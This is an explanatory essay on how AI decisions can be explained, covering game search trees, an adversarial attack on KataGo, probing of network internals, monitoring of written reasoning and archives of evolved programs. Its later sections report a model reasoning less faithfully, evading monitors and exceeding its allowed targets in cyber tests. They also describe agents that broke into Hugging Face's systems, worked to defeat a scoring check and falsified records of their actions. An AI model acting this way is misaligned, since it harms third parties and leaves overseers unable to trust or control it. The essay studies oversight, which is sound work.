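The simplest test is to compare the move with the highest prior with the move the program played. A stored tree that includes the priors is enough. In the example, the network's first choice was A and the program played B, so the search changed the choice. The test also works for Leela in normal play, because Leela adds no noise to the priors and its optional setting for sharpening or flattening them keeps their order the same.

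Repeating the test over many decisions shows how often the search changes the choice, but not how much the changes matter, since a single better move can win a game. To measure their effect, researchers switch off the search and see how much weaker the program becomes. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did this for AlphaZero and Leela in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs and tested the programs on 10,000 chess puzzles.

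| Program | Measure | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero | Puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela | Rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela | Puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The policy-only version plays the move with the highest prior. The value-only version tries every legal move and chooses the one that leaves the opponent with the worst score, so it already looks one move ahead.

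Search made a large difference to both programs. It raised Leela's rating 566 points above that of its policy network, and under the standard rating formula a player with that advantage should score about 96%. The puzzle results also show that search changed Leela's play in at least 11% of the puzzles and AlphaZero's in at least 39%, since a program solves a puzzle only if it finds the whole solution. Puzzles are unusually difficult positions, however, and the share in ordinary play could be much lower.

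The benefit also depends on how far the program searches. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) tested a chess model with a beam search, which kept only the three most promising lines at each step. The model's rating rose from 2115 when it looked two moves ahead to 2593 when it looked six moves ahead. The gain from each extra move shrank from 203 points to 55.

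### Strong chess without a search

Chess networks can now play well without search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish. To choose a move, the network runs just once for each legal move. It earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network design that raised Leela's rating with search by more than 100 points. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 for a network of this design playing without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

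Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks, noting that the one rated 2895 against people on Lichess was rated only 2299 in the tournament between programs. Online ratings also run well above ratings from in-person games, and nobody has evaluated these networks at the slow time limits of classical chess. The earlier *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) is similarly cautious. It describes a Lichess bot that used only Leela's policy network and reached ratings above 2600, which the paper considers clearly below the best human players.

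Miłosz and colleagues also tested the newer network on positions with a forced checkmate.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Very little of the decline comes from the network having to find more moves in longer mates. If each move were as easy as a mate in one, the network would solve more than 99% of the mates in five. A search should help most on long mates, and a tree is also well suited to explaining them, because every line ends in a checkmate that the rules score exactly.

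When the network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice in 71% of cases, so a search would often need to examine only one alternative to correct the mistake. In a quick correction described in *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela's search switched to the winning move after 11 positions and found the forced mate after 15. In another position, the policy network favoured the wrong move, and Leela had not found the win after searching more than a million positions. According to the paper, an ordinary alpha-beta program would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

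Puzzle scores don't reliably indicate playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Search may therefore add more than a little in whole games even when the network scores almost as well on puzzles without it.

### When planning at the moment of decision matters

Calculation helps in chess but may not help in other tasks. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, using MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of actions. Their eight tasks included Atari games, 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full version of MuZero scores 100%.

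Without search during testing, a version trained with only one-step lookahead had a median score of 46.7%, and a version trained with the full search scored 90.3%. Adding search at test time raised the score by another 9.7 points, to 100%. In another comparison, switching off the search in fully trained agents lowered the score by 7.4 points. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a simulated two-part pendulum, benefited strongly from search at test time.

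In the other tasks, most of the benefit of search was already in the network by the end of training. A trained agent's search tree may therefore explain little about its choices, because the agent would have done nearly as well without it. But similar scores don't prove that the search left the choices unchanged, since it could often replace one action with another that is equally good. A more direct test is to compare the chosen action with the one the network gave the highest prior.

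Suppose the search leaves the network's first choice unchanged in 95 of 100 decisions. In those 95, the tree shows which alternatives the program tested and that none of them replaced the first choice. The program did check the network's preference, but an explanation that credited the search with that preference would be misleading. In the other five decisions, the tree shows which positions led the program to choose a different action. Those five are the best place to start for a user who wants to know what the search contributed.

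Hamrick and colleagues also found a reason to distrust the scores of rarely visited actions. They replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines all actions to the same depth, and had the agent take the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator in place of MuZero's learned predictions. In Sokoban, where the agent has five actions, a search just long enough to try each action once did much worse than the policy network alone.

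Their explanation is that the value network makes larger errors on actions with low priors. The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search away from positions that the value network scores inaccurately. This is a problem for targeted expansion, because the extra simulations may rely on the value network where it is least accurate.

### Trees of latent states

MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, builds its tree with three learned parts instead of the exact rules of the game:

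- The representation network turns the current board or screen into a latent state.
- The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction network takes a latent state and returns the priors and a value.

Only the state at the top of MuZero's search tree comes from an observation. The dynamics network produces every other state from the one above it. In training, MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and the results of its searches, but not what the board or screen will look like. Its latent states can therefore follow any internal rules that lead to good predictions.

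People can still read the actions in the tree. In Go, someone could play one branch's moves on a real board and see the position they should lead to. But the priors and values depend on the latent state, which may not represent that position. Lam and colleagues exclude MuZero from their rule-checking method for this reason.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted the latent states of an agent learning MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill. After training, states with similar values lay close together. But states only a few actions apart also have similar values in this task, so the plot cannot show whether the network learned to represent similarity in value or closeness in actions.

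In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained five MuZero agents, for 9×9 Go, Gomoku and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder to each agent, a network that learned to reconstruct the board or screen from the latent state. They then compared the reconstructions with the actual boards and screens up to 20 steps later.

In Go and Gomoku, the reconstructed boards were accurate for the first few steps but blurry by step 20. The Atari reconstructions were worse, particularly for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not recover the ball even from the current screen, before the dynamics network had predicted anything. Errors were also larger in unfamiliar positions from early in training. The agents were trained to predict only five steps ahead, which may be why the Atari reconstructions got so much worse after that.

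Guei and colleagues also decoded the states in a Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions, but the tree contained illegal positions too. In one branch, a player put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White made five in a row after Black had won. The decoded boards became blurry in these illegal states, which suggests that the states were unfamiliar to the network. Illegal states became more common as the game neared its end and as the tree grew.

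These impossible continuations had little effect on the accuracy of the network's value estimates. After White's late five in a row, the network still predicted a win for Black. Across 500 games, its estimates remained accurate for about ten steps after the game should have ended. As in Tug of War, a state that breaks the rules is not necessarily the cause of a bad move.

Averaging can also make the search more reliable than its value estimates for individual states. In Go, the value errors grew as the network predicted further ahead, but the error of the average over 15 or 30 steps was much smaller, because values that were too high offset values that were too low. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, which suggests the errors were mostly in the same direction. Searching more improved play in Go and Gomoku, made no difference in Pong, and eventually reduced the scores in Breakout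 and Ms. Pacman.

These results come from agents that learned to support a decoder, so they do not show how readable the latent states of an ordinary MuZero agent are. A decoded picture may also differ from what the prediction network uses. If the ball is missing from a reconstruction, the latent state may not encode it, or the decoder may have failed to recover it. Still, adding the decoder did not greatly change the agents' overall performance, so a designer who wants a more readable tree could include one from the start.

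### A complete record of a wrong evaluation

A search can still be wrong because of its networks, even when the board is readable and the rules are exact. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. The same adversary loses to human amateurs.

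KataGo lost most of these games even with very long searches.

| Simulations per KataGo move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

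For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A search tree from before the collapse would have shown thousands of simulations pointing to an almost certain win. Even if that tree was complete and the program had combined its scores correctly, the evaluation was still wrong.

The number of simulations is falsely reassuring here. The averaging that Silver and colleagues expect to cancel errors does so only if some scores are too high and others too low. If the network overrates nearly every position that contains the ring, thousands of simulations repeat the same mistake, because almost all their scores come from that one network. More search helps only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, which would fit the adversary's falling success rate in the table.

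The weakness extended beyond one program and one sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have used it to beat several other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then almost stopped winning against the newer networks. But after further training, it won 47% of 400 games against one of those networks at 4,096 simulations per move.

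*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports two more attacks. A new version of the adversary beat a KataGo network from December 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the latest attacks to the training data. Another adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations. It still captured a ring, but a larger and more oblong one.

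### Can the tree locate the fault?

The tree is still useful after a defeat even if bad play comes from errors in the learned parts, as Lam and colleagues argue, because it records the scores the program relied on. Someone who knew that KataGo's ring was lost could open a tree from a few moves earlier, follow the principal variation and find the positions that the network had wrongly scored as wins. A single forward pass through a policy network leaves no such record.

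This can help developers, who need examples of bad evaluations to train against. KataGo's developers trained it on positions of this kind, taken from the attacks rather than from stored trees. It learned to resist the original adversary but remained vulnerable to later versions of the attack. The developers could not tell from the positions the network had misjudged which others it would misjudge.

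To locate the fault, someone also has to know the right evaluation. A reader can easily spot the error when a base regains health in Tug of War, but no rule of Go shows that a 99% chance of winning is wrong. Before the capture, a reader with only KataGo's tree would have had little reason to doubt that estimate. Comparing it with another network's might have raised doubts, since the adversary's own predictions were less confident and changed more slowly. But other strong Go programs share the weakness, so their agreement could also be falsely reassuring.

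A reader who found the bad value in a MuZero tree would still not know which network caused it. The dynamics network may have produced the wrong latent state, or the prediction network may have scored a correct one badly. To tell these apart, the reader would have to decode the state and trust the decoder.

Even in Go, where the tree's board positions are exact, the tree can show only where the evaluation went wrong. To investigate why, Wang and colleagues had to look inside KataGo's network. They compared its internal numbers for two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The numbers were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed strongly in a few channels, which are separate sets of numbers within a layer.

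## Is a single pass through a policy network harder to explain?

When a program plays from a policy network without a search, anyone investigating a bad move has to look inside the network, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. But the decision is easy to record, because anyone who stores the position and the network's weights can repeat the forward pass and get the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the program always plays the most probable move, it will play the same move again, whereas AlphaGo's search might choose a different one.

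The replay also reproduces every intermediate number in the calculation. These numbers are hard to interpret because, as with latent states, nobody has assigned them a meaning. Researchers have to discover what, if anything, they represent.

A forward pass also contains no list of futures that the program examined and rejected. It does rank the moves, so a user who asks "why A rather than B?" learns that the network ranked A higher, but not what would follow either move.

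One workaround is to train a second, readable model to imitate the network. Saulières lists 34 works that do this for agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and half of them use a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. But a decision tree can choose the same action as the network for a different reason, so its explanation may be plausible without being faithful to the network. To find out why the network itself chose an action, researchers have to study its inputs and internal numbers.

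### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a network's input, showing which regions affected the output most. One way to make one is to blur a small part of the screen, run the network again and measure how much the output changes, then repeat for the other parts.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested what people infer from saliency maps. One example is Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known explanation, trained agents open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel, which seems to support this explanation.

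If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighted region should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by reflecting the bricks from left to right, and in a second version they also reflected the ball and paddle. The pattern disappeared in both versions. They concluded that the hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels.

The map correctly showed that those pixels mattered in the original frame, because altering them changed the network's output. The mistake was to infer that the agent aims at tunnels. The reflection test does not show that the tunnel was irrelevant to the original move, because the agent may have met few tunnels on the other side of the wall in training and learned something that works only on one side.

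Researchers seldom make such checks. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

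Blurring also produces screens that the game could never show, and a network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it plays. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend changing the game itself, for example by moving the bricks, and using saliency maps only to suggest hypotheses.

### Reading a plan from a network

A saliency map highlights parts of the input. To find out what a network represents internally, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact from the network's internal numbers. If a simple probe succeeds, the network probably holds the fact in an accessible form.

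The facts are usually concepts that people already have. McGrath and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero in this way in 2022, and Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to grandmasters. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan, which is closer to a search tree than a concept is.

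The agent plays Sokoban on an 8×8 grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead should help. The agent has no search and no separate model of the game. It runs its layers three times before each move and carries a memory from one move to the next, so it is not quite a single-pass system.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The labels came from the agent's later moves in 3,000 games, and the test used another 1,000. The simplest probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, and had 160 adjustable parameters, too few to compute a plan on its own.

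These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the agent's internal numbers. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could also watch the paths change as the agent computed. In one level, the agent first planned to take a box along a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. Several paths grew at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target.

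This comes close to recovering the rejected futures that a forward pass seems to lack. But the arrows are the probe's reconstruction of the agent's plans, and some of the reconstructed plans had gaps, such as a missing arrow on a square the box had to cross. A reader can't tell whether the agent's plan had the gap or the probe misread it.

A more basic doubt is that a probe finds only a correlation, and a network can hold information that it never uses. A probe could correctly predict that a box will go left whether or not that plan affected the network's next move. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the internal numbers that represent the plan and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Bush and colleagues report that doing this let them steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan they chose.

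### Testing a cause inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* gives the clearest figures on interventions of this kind. It studies Leela's policy network without the search, to test whether the network computes future moves or only recognises patterns on the current board. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and each layer holds a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

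In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the rook's move, perhaps on h4, and that information should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the right move.
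2. They make a small change to the board that alters the network's preferred move but has little effect on a weaker version of Leela.
3. They run the original puzzle again, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
4. They measure how much less likely the right move has become.

Across 22,500 puzzles, replacing the layer 10 numbers for the square where the player's next move would land, such as h4, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Among squares that played no obvious part in the solution, even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

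In a second, more precise test, the researchers set one of the network's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million. These weights determine how much information each square draws from each of the others. The chosen weight often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first, from h4 to g6 in the example. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing it reduced the odds of the right move at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18% would. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same group together.

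A trained probe also identified the player's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. That alone would show only that the network holds this information, but together with the interventions it is good evidence that the network uses the information to choose its move.

So a forward pass, much like a principal variation, can support the explanation that the network chose the knight move partly because of the rook move that would follow. Running all the experiments took only about a day on one fast graphics processor. But someone first had to guess where the network might store such information and design a test for it, whereas anyone with a search tree can read the line directly.

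The method also depends on knowing the answer. The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that Leela solved and the weaker version did not. They excluded Leela's failures because they would not have known which squares to test if the network had been following some other line. The method therefore leaves out mistakes, which are what an investigator usually needs to explain.

The selection also favors puzzles in which the first move and the opponent's reply land on the same square, often because the player sacrifices a piece. These make up 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the unfiltered ones, and the effects were weaker where the two squares differed. The researchers do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

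Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the tests on puzzles it calls forgotten, to see whether look-ahead had failed on them or had worked and then been overridden. It concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead. Finding a good line inside a network is therefore not enough to explain the move, because something else in the same pass may have decided it.

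### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, often includes options that the model rejected, so it seems to provide the readable record that a forward pass lacks.

A language model's written reasoning, however, is less closely connected to its answer than a search tree is to the chosen move. In the earlier example with three moves, swapping the visit counts of A and B just before the choice would have made the program play A instead of B. We know this without an experiment because it follows from the rule for choosing a move. A language model produces its answer in further forward passes, which take the written reasoning as input along with the rest of the conversation. No rule makes the answer follow from the reasoning, so the text can leave out something that influenced the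 answer or include something that did not.

To test for omissions, researchers can change something in the model's task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the change affects its answers. A second language model, called the monitor, then reads the reasoning and judges whether the change influenced the answers. If the hint changed the answer but the monitor finds no sign of its influence, the reasoning was probably incomplete, though the monitor may have missed the evidence.

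OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a set of tests that includes this kind. It compares Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that saw only the reasoning generally did worse with Astra, mostly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and was more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from the two models.

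In two tests, the gap did not close. The change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning seemed to justify them independently of the change. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this kind of plausible but unfaithful explanation. OpenAI could detect it because it had compared Astra's answers with and without the change, which a reader with a single transcript could not do.

However, in one of the same two tests, the one on health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed this.

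The opposite problem is that a consideration can appear in the reasoning without settling the choice. This happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. In a set of runs chosen as likely to show the problem, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets it was allowed to act on, but often went beyond them anyway. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, out-of-scope actions of this kind fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. The wording of the instructions therefore made a difference, which nobody could have established by reading the reasoning alone.

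In its reasoning, Astra also often raised the possibility that the environment was a simulation, which it was. The institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions and is running further experiments to find out.

### Will written reasoning stay informative?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and that OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

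The first point is only partly reassuring, because it applies only to the findings about deliberate evasion. Astra received no such instruction in the tests with hints, and its reasoning was less informative in those too. The second point concerns how Astra behaves, not whether its reasoning explains the behaviour.

A more capable model may need to write out less of its reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by how long they take people, may be about ten times as long as those earlier models could do. For such tasks, an investigator has only the unlabelled numbers of the forward pass to examine.

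Future models could do more of their work inside the network. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly and so can do more computing before producing any text. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until models' reasoning was completely opaque, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains. It is quite confident that changes in the architecture do not explain this, and is still investigating the cause.

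Researchers had expected written reasoning to be a temporary advantage. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents. OpenAI now says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well. It says it is exploring alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal numbers. Those monitors would be a practical use of probes, and would raise the same question of whether the information they find drives the model.

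### Reconstructing a motive after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to work out why from the agents' own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members from METR, a research organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have.

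METR concluded that about 700 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR needed the agents' written reasoning to reach this conclusion. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that the program would accept, but they wrongly believed that it would also read their transcripts and disqualify answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and someone who had only a list of the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they put so much effort into getting past one.

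To examine motives more systematically, the investigators had language models label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
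| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows overlap too much to show which reason mattered more. When the models had to choose one main motive for each agent, they assigned about 60% of agents to the scoring program and about 30% to solutions or other agents' records. METR thinks these two motives are often hard to separate, and it did not have time to check the labels carefully. Other evidence also supports METR's conclusion. Before the attack, most message board activity consisted of projects to get past the supposed check, and many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

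The reasoning also showed that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." From a log of its actions alone, this agent might have seemed to have misunderstood its instructions.

Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scoring program to read it.

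The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misrepresented some of what it read. An explanation of an agent's motive based on such a summary therefore depends on both the model that wrote the reasoning and the model that interpreted it.

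How the agents came to behave this way during training was outside METR's remit. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took on work that other agents assigned them, but the investigators did not pursue this.

METR also could not test the motive by experiment, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident and METR could not query. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, could change Astra's instructions and count how often its behaviour changed. METR could report what the agents had written about the scoring program, but could not find out whether they would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that nobody would check their transcripts.

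## What do archives of candidate programs show about why a program won?

The candidate archive from an evolutionary search is easier to test than the Hugging Face transcripts because it contains programs. Anyone who has the archive and the evaluator can rerun a program, edit a line and see how the score changes, even if the language model that wrote it is no longer available.

Someone who asks why a program won usually wants to know what makes it score well, how the search arrived at it, or why the language model made the edits that led to it. Saying that it had the highest score is faithful but unhelpful, like saying that a Go program played its most visited move. The program's code, its lineage and the model's reasoning are separate pieces of evidence, and an archive may contain only some of them.

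### How the search makes a new program

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve open problems. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It samples two programs from the archive, favouring those with high scores.
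2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, as version 0 and version 1, followed by the heading of an empty version 2. A language model writes the missing code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program stayed within its time and memory limits and gave valid output, FunSearch adds it to the archive.

*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) gives a small example of the second step. A model asked to rephrase the expression (x0 * x1) + (1 - 0) returns (x0 * x1) + 1. The two expressions always have the same value, so this edit could not change a score. FunSearch needed about a million attempts to get its results.

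Chance affects which programs have descendants. FunSearch divides its archive into separate populations, called islands, and takes both parents from the same island. Within the island, it groups programs that have the same scores on every test input, then picks a group with probability

P(group) = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all groups)

A lower T makes FunSearch more likely to draw a high-scoring group. With two groups scoring 10 and 12, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being drawn at T = 2 and an 88% chance at T = 1. A promising program may therefore have no descendants only because FunSearch never drew it, much as MCTS may hardly examine a good move.

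AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), uses the same basic loop. A language model "mutates" some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user usually provides, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The user also describes the problem in ordinary language, and the description becomes part of the prompt.

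### What a full record contains

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of these records. Its dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of four open-source systems on 16 tasks. Six are mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten come from programming contests. Five language models wrote the edits. Each run had 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total.

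EvoTrace stores six kinds of record.

| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Run | Task, system, model settings, evaluator, starting program, search budget |
| Candidate | Complete source code, iteration, parents, validity, score |
| Evaluation | Output, error messages, running time, other measurements |
| Edge | Link from parent to child, and the operation that produced the child |
| Context | The prompt, with any example programs and summaries that the model saw |
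| Replay environment | Software, time limits and hardware needed to run the evaluator again |

The context record matters because the prompt may include archived programs other than the parent, and the model can take ideas from them. A reader who traces the lineage only through parent-child edges would credit those ideas to the wrong program, or to the model.

An archive that a system keeps for its own use contains less. FunSearch discards programs that fail, and every four hours it empties the worse half of its islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve adds only the top-ranked correct programs to its database. Discarding weak programs makes sense for a search, but it removes many of the foils that a user might ask about. If an engineer asks why the winner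 doesn't use a certain method, the true answer may be that three candidates used it and crashed. The archive won't show that, so the engineer can find out only if the developers logged failures separately. The EvoTrace dataset, by contrast, includes the 1,708 programs that GEPA rejected out of 2,137.

### Reading the winning program

A programmer can often learn why a program works by reading it, without knowing anything about the search that produced it. FunSearch's best-known results concern cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The winning program contains a function that gives every point a priority, and a fixed procedure adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would put three in a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues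 noticed that a point's priority depends on whether coordinates equally far from the start and end of its coordinate list are the same. They simplified the code by hand into an explicit description of the set.

In a related problem, reading the code led to a better result. FunSearch had found a structure with 12 coordinates that mathematicians can use to build large cap sets in higher dimensions. The code treated the coordinates as four groups of three, which suggested that cycling the three coordinates in a group might leave the structure unchanged. The researchers confirmed this, then had FunSearch search only for structures with this symmetry, which let it work in up to 24 dimensions. The original program had raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the new search raised it to 2.2202.

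This explanation is unusually well supported because the researchers read a pattern in the code, checked it on the output and used it to find something new. It explains the program's result but not how the search came to write the program. A program found by luck would have been just as informative. Luck did play a part in the eight-dimensional record, which only four of 140 runs reached.

FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The search started from "best fit", which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. The evolved rule chooses that bin only when the item would leave almost no space in it, and otherwise prefers a bin with more room. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that this avoids small gaps that no later item is likely to fill. With 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for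 best fit.

These programs are easy to read partly because FunSearch favours short ones. On the mathematical tasks in EvoTrace, the best program at the end of a run was typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70% more numerical constants. A reader can see that a constant is 0.99992 and how the program uses it, but can seldom tell from the code why 0.99992 is better than 0.9999.

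### Following a lineage

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real sequence of edits with their scores, made using an interface for inspecting an evolutionary search and intervening in it. One of the authors, a specialist in algorithm design, used the interface for about 16 hours over seven days on a contest problem about routing traffic through a large computing cluster. Each program had 50 seconds to run. The search ran automatically until it had produced 92 programs, and then he began to steer it.

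| Program | Parents | What the expert asked for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-91 | Chosen automatically | Nothing | 44k |
| N-94 | N-91 | Keep searching until just before the time limit | 44.5k |
| N-99 | N-91 and N-65 | Combine the two programs' methods | 45.0k |

He made the first intervention because the evaluation records showed that none of the leading programs he examined had run for longer than 20 seconds, which left more than half of their time unused. The score then rose as he expected, so the extra time probably helped, although the model may have changed other things in the same edit.

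The reason for N-99's gain is less clear. The expert thought that a method in N-65 would complement N-91, and the combined program scored about 1,000 points more than N-91. The gain may have come from N-65's method, from the way the model joined the two programs, or from a change that nobody had requested. The parent links also show that N-99 did not descend from N-94, though the order of the scores could mislead a reader into thinking that it improved on N-94.

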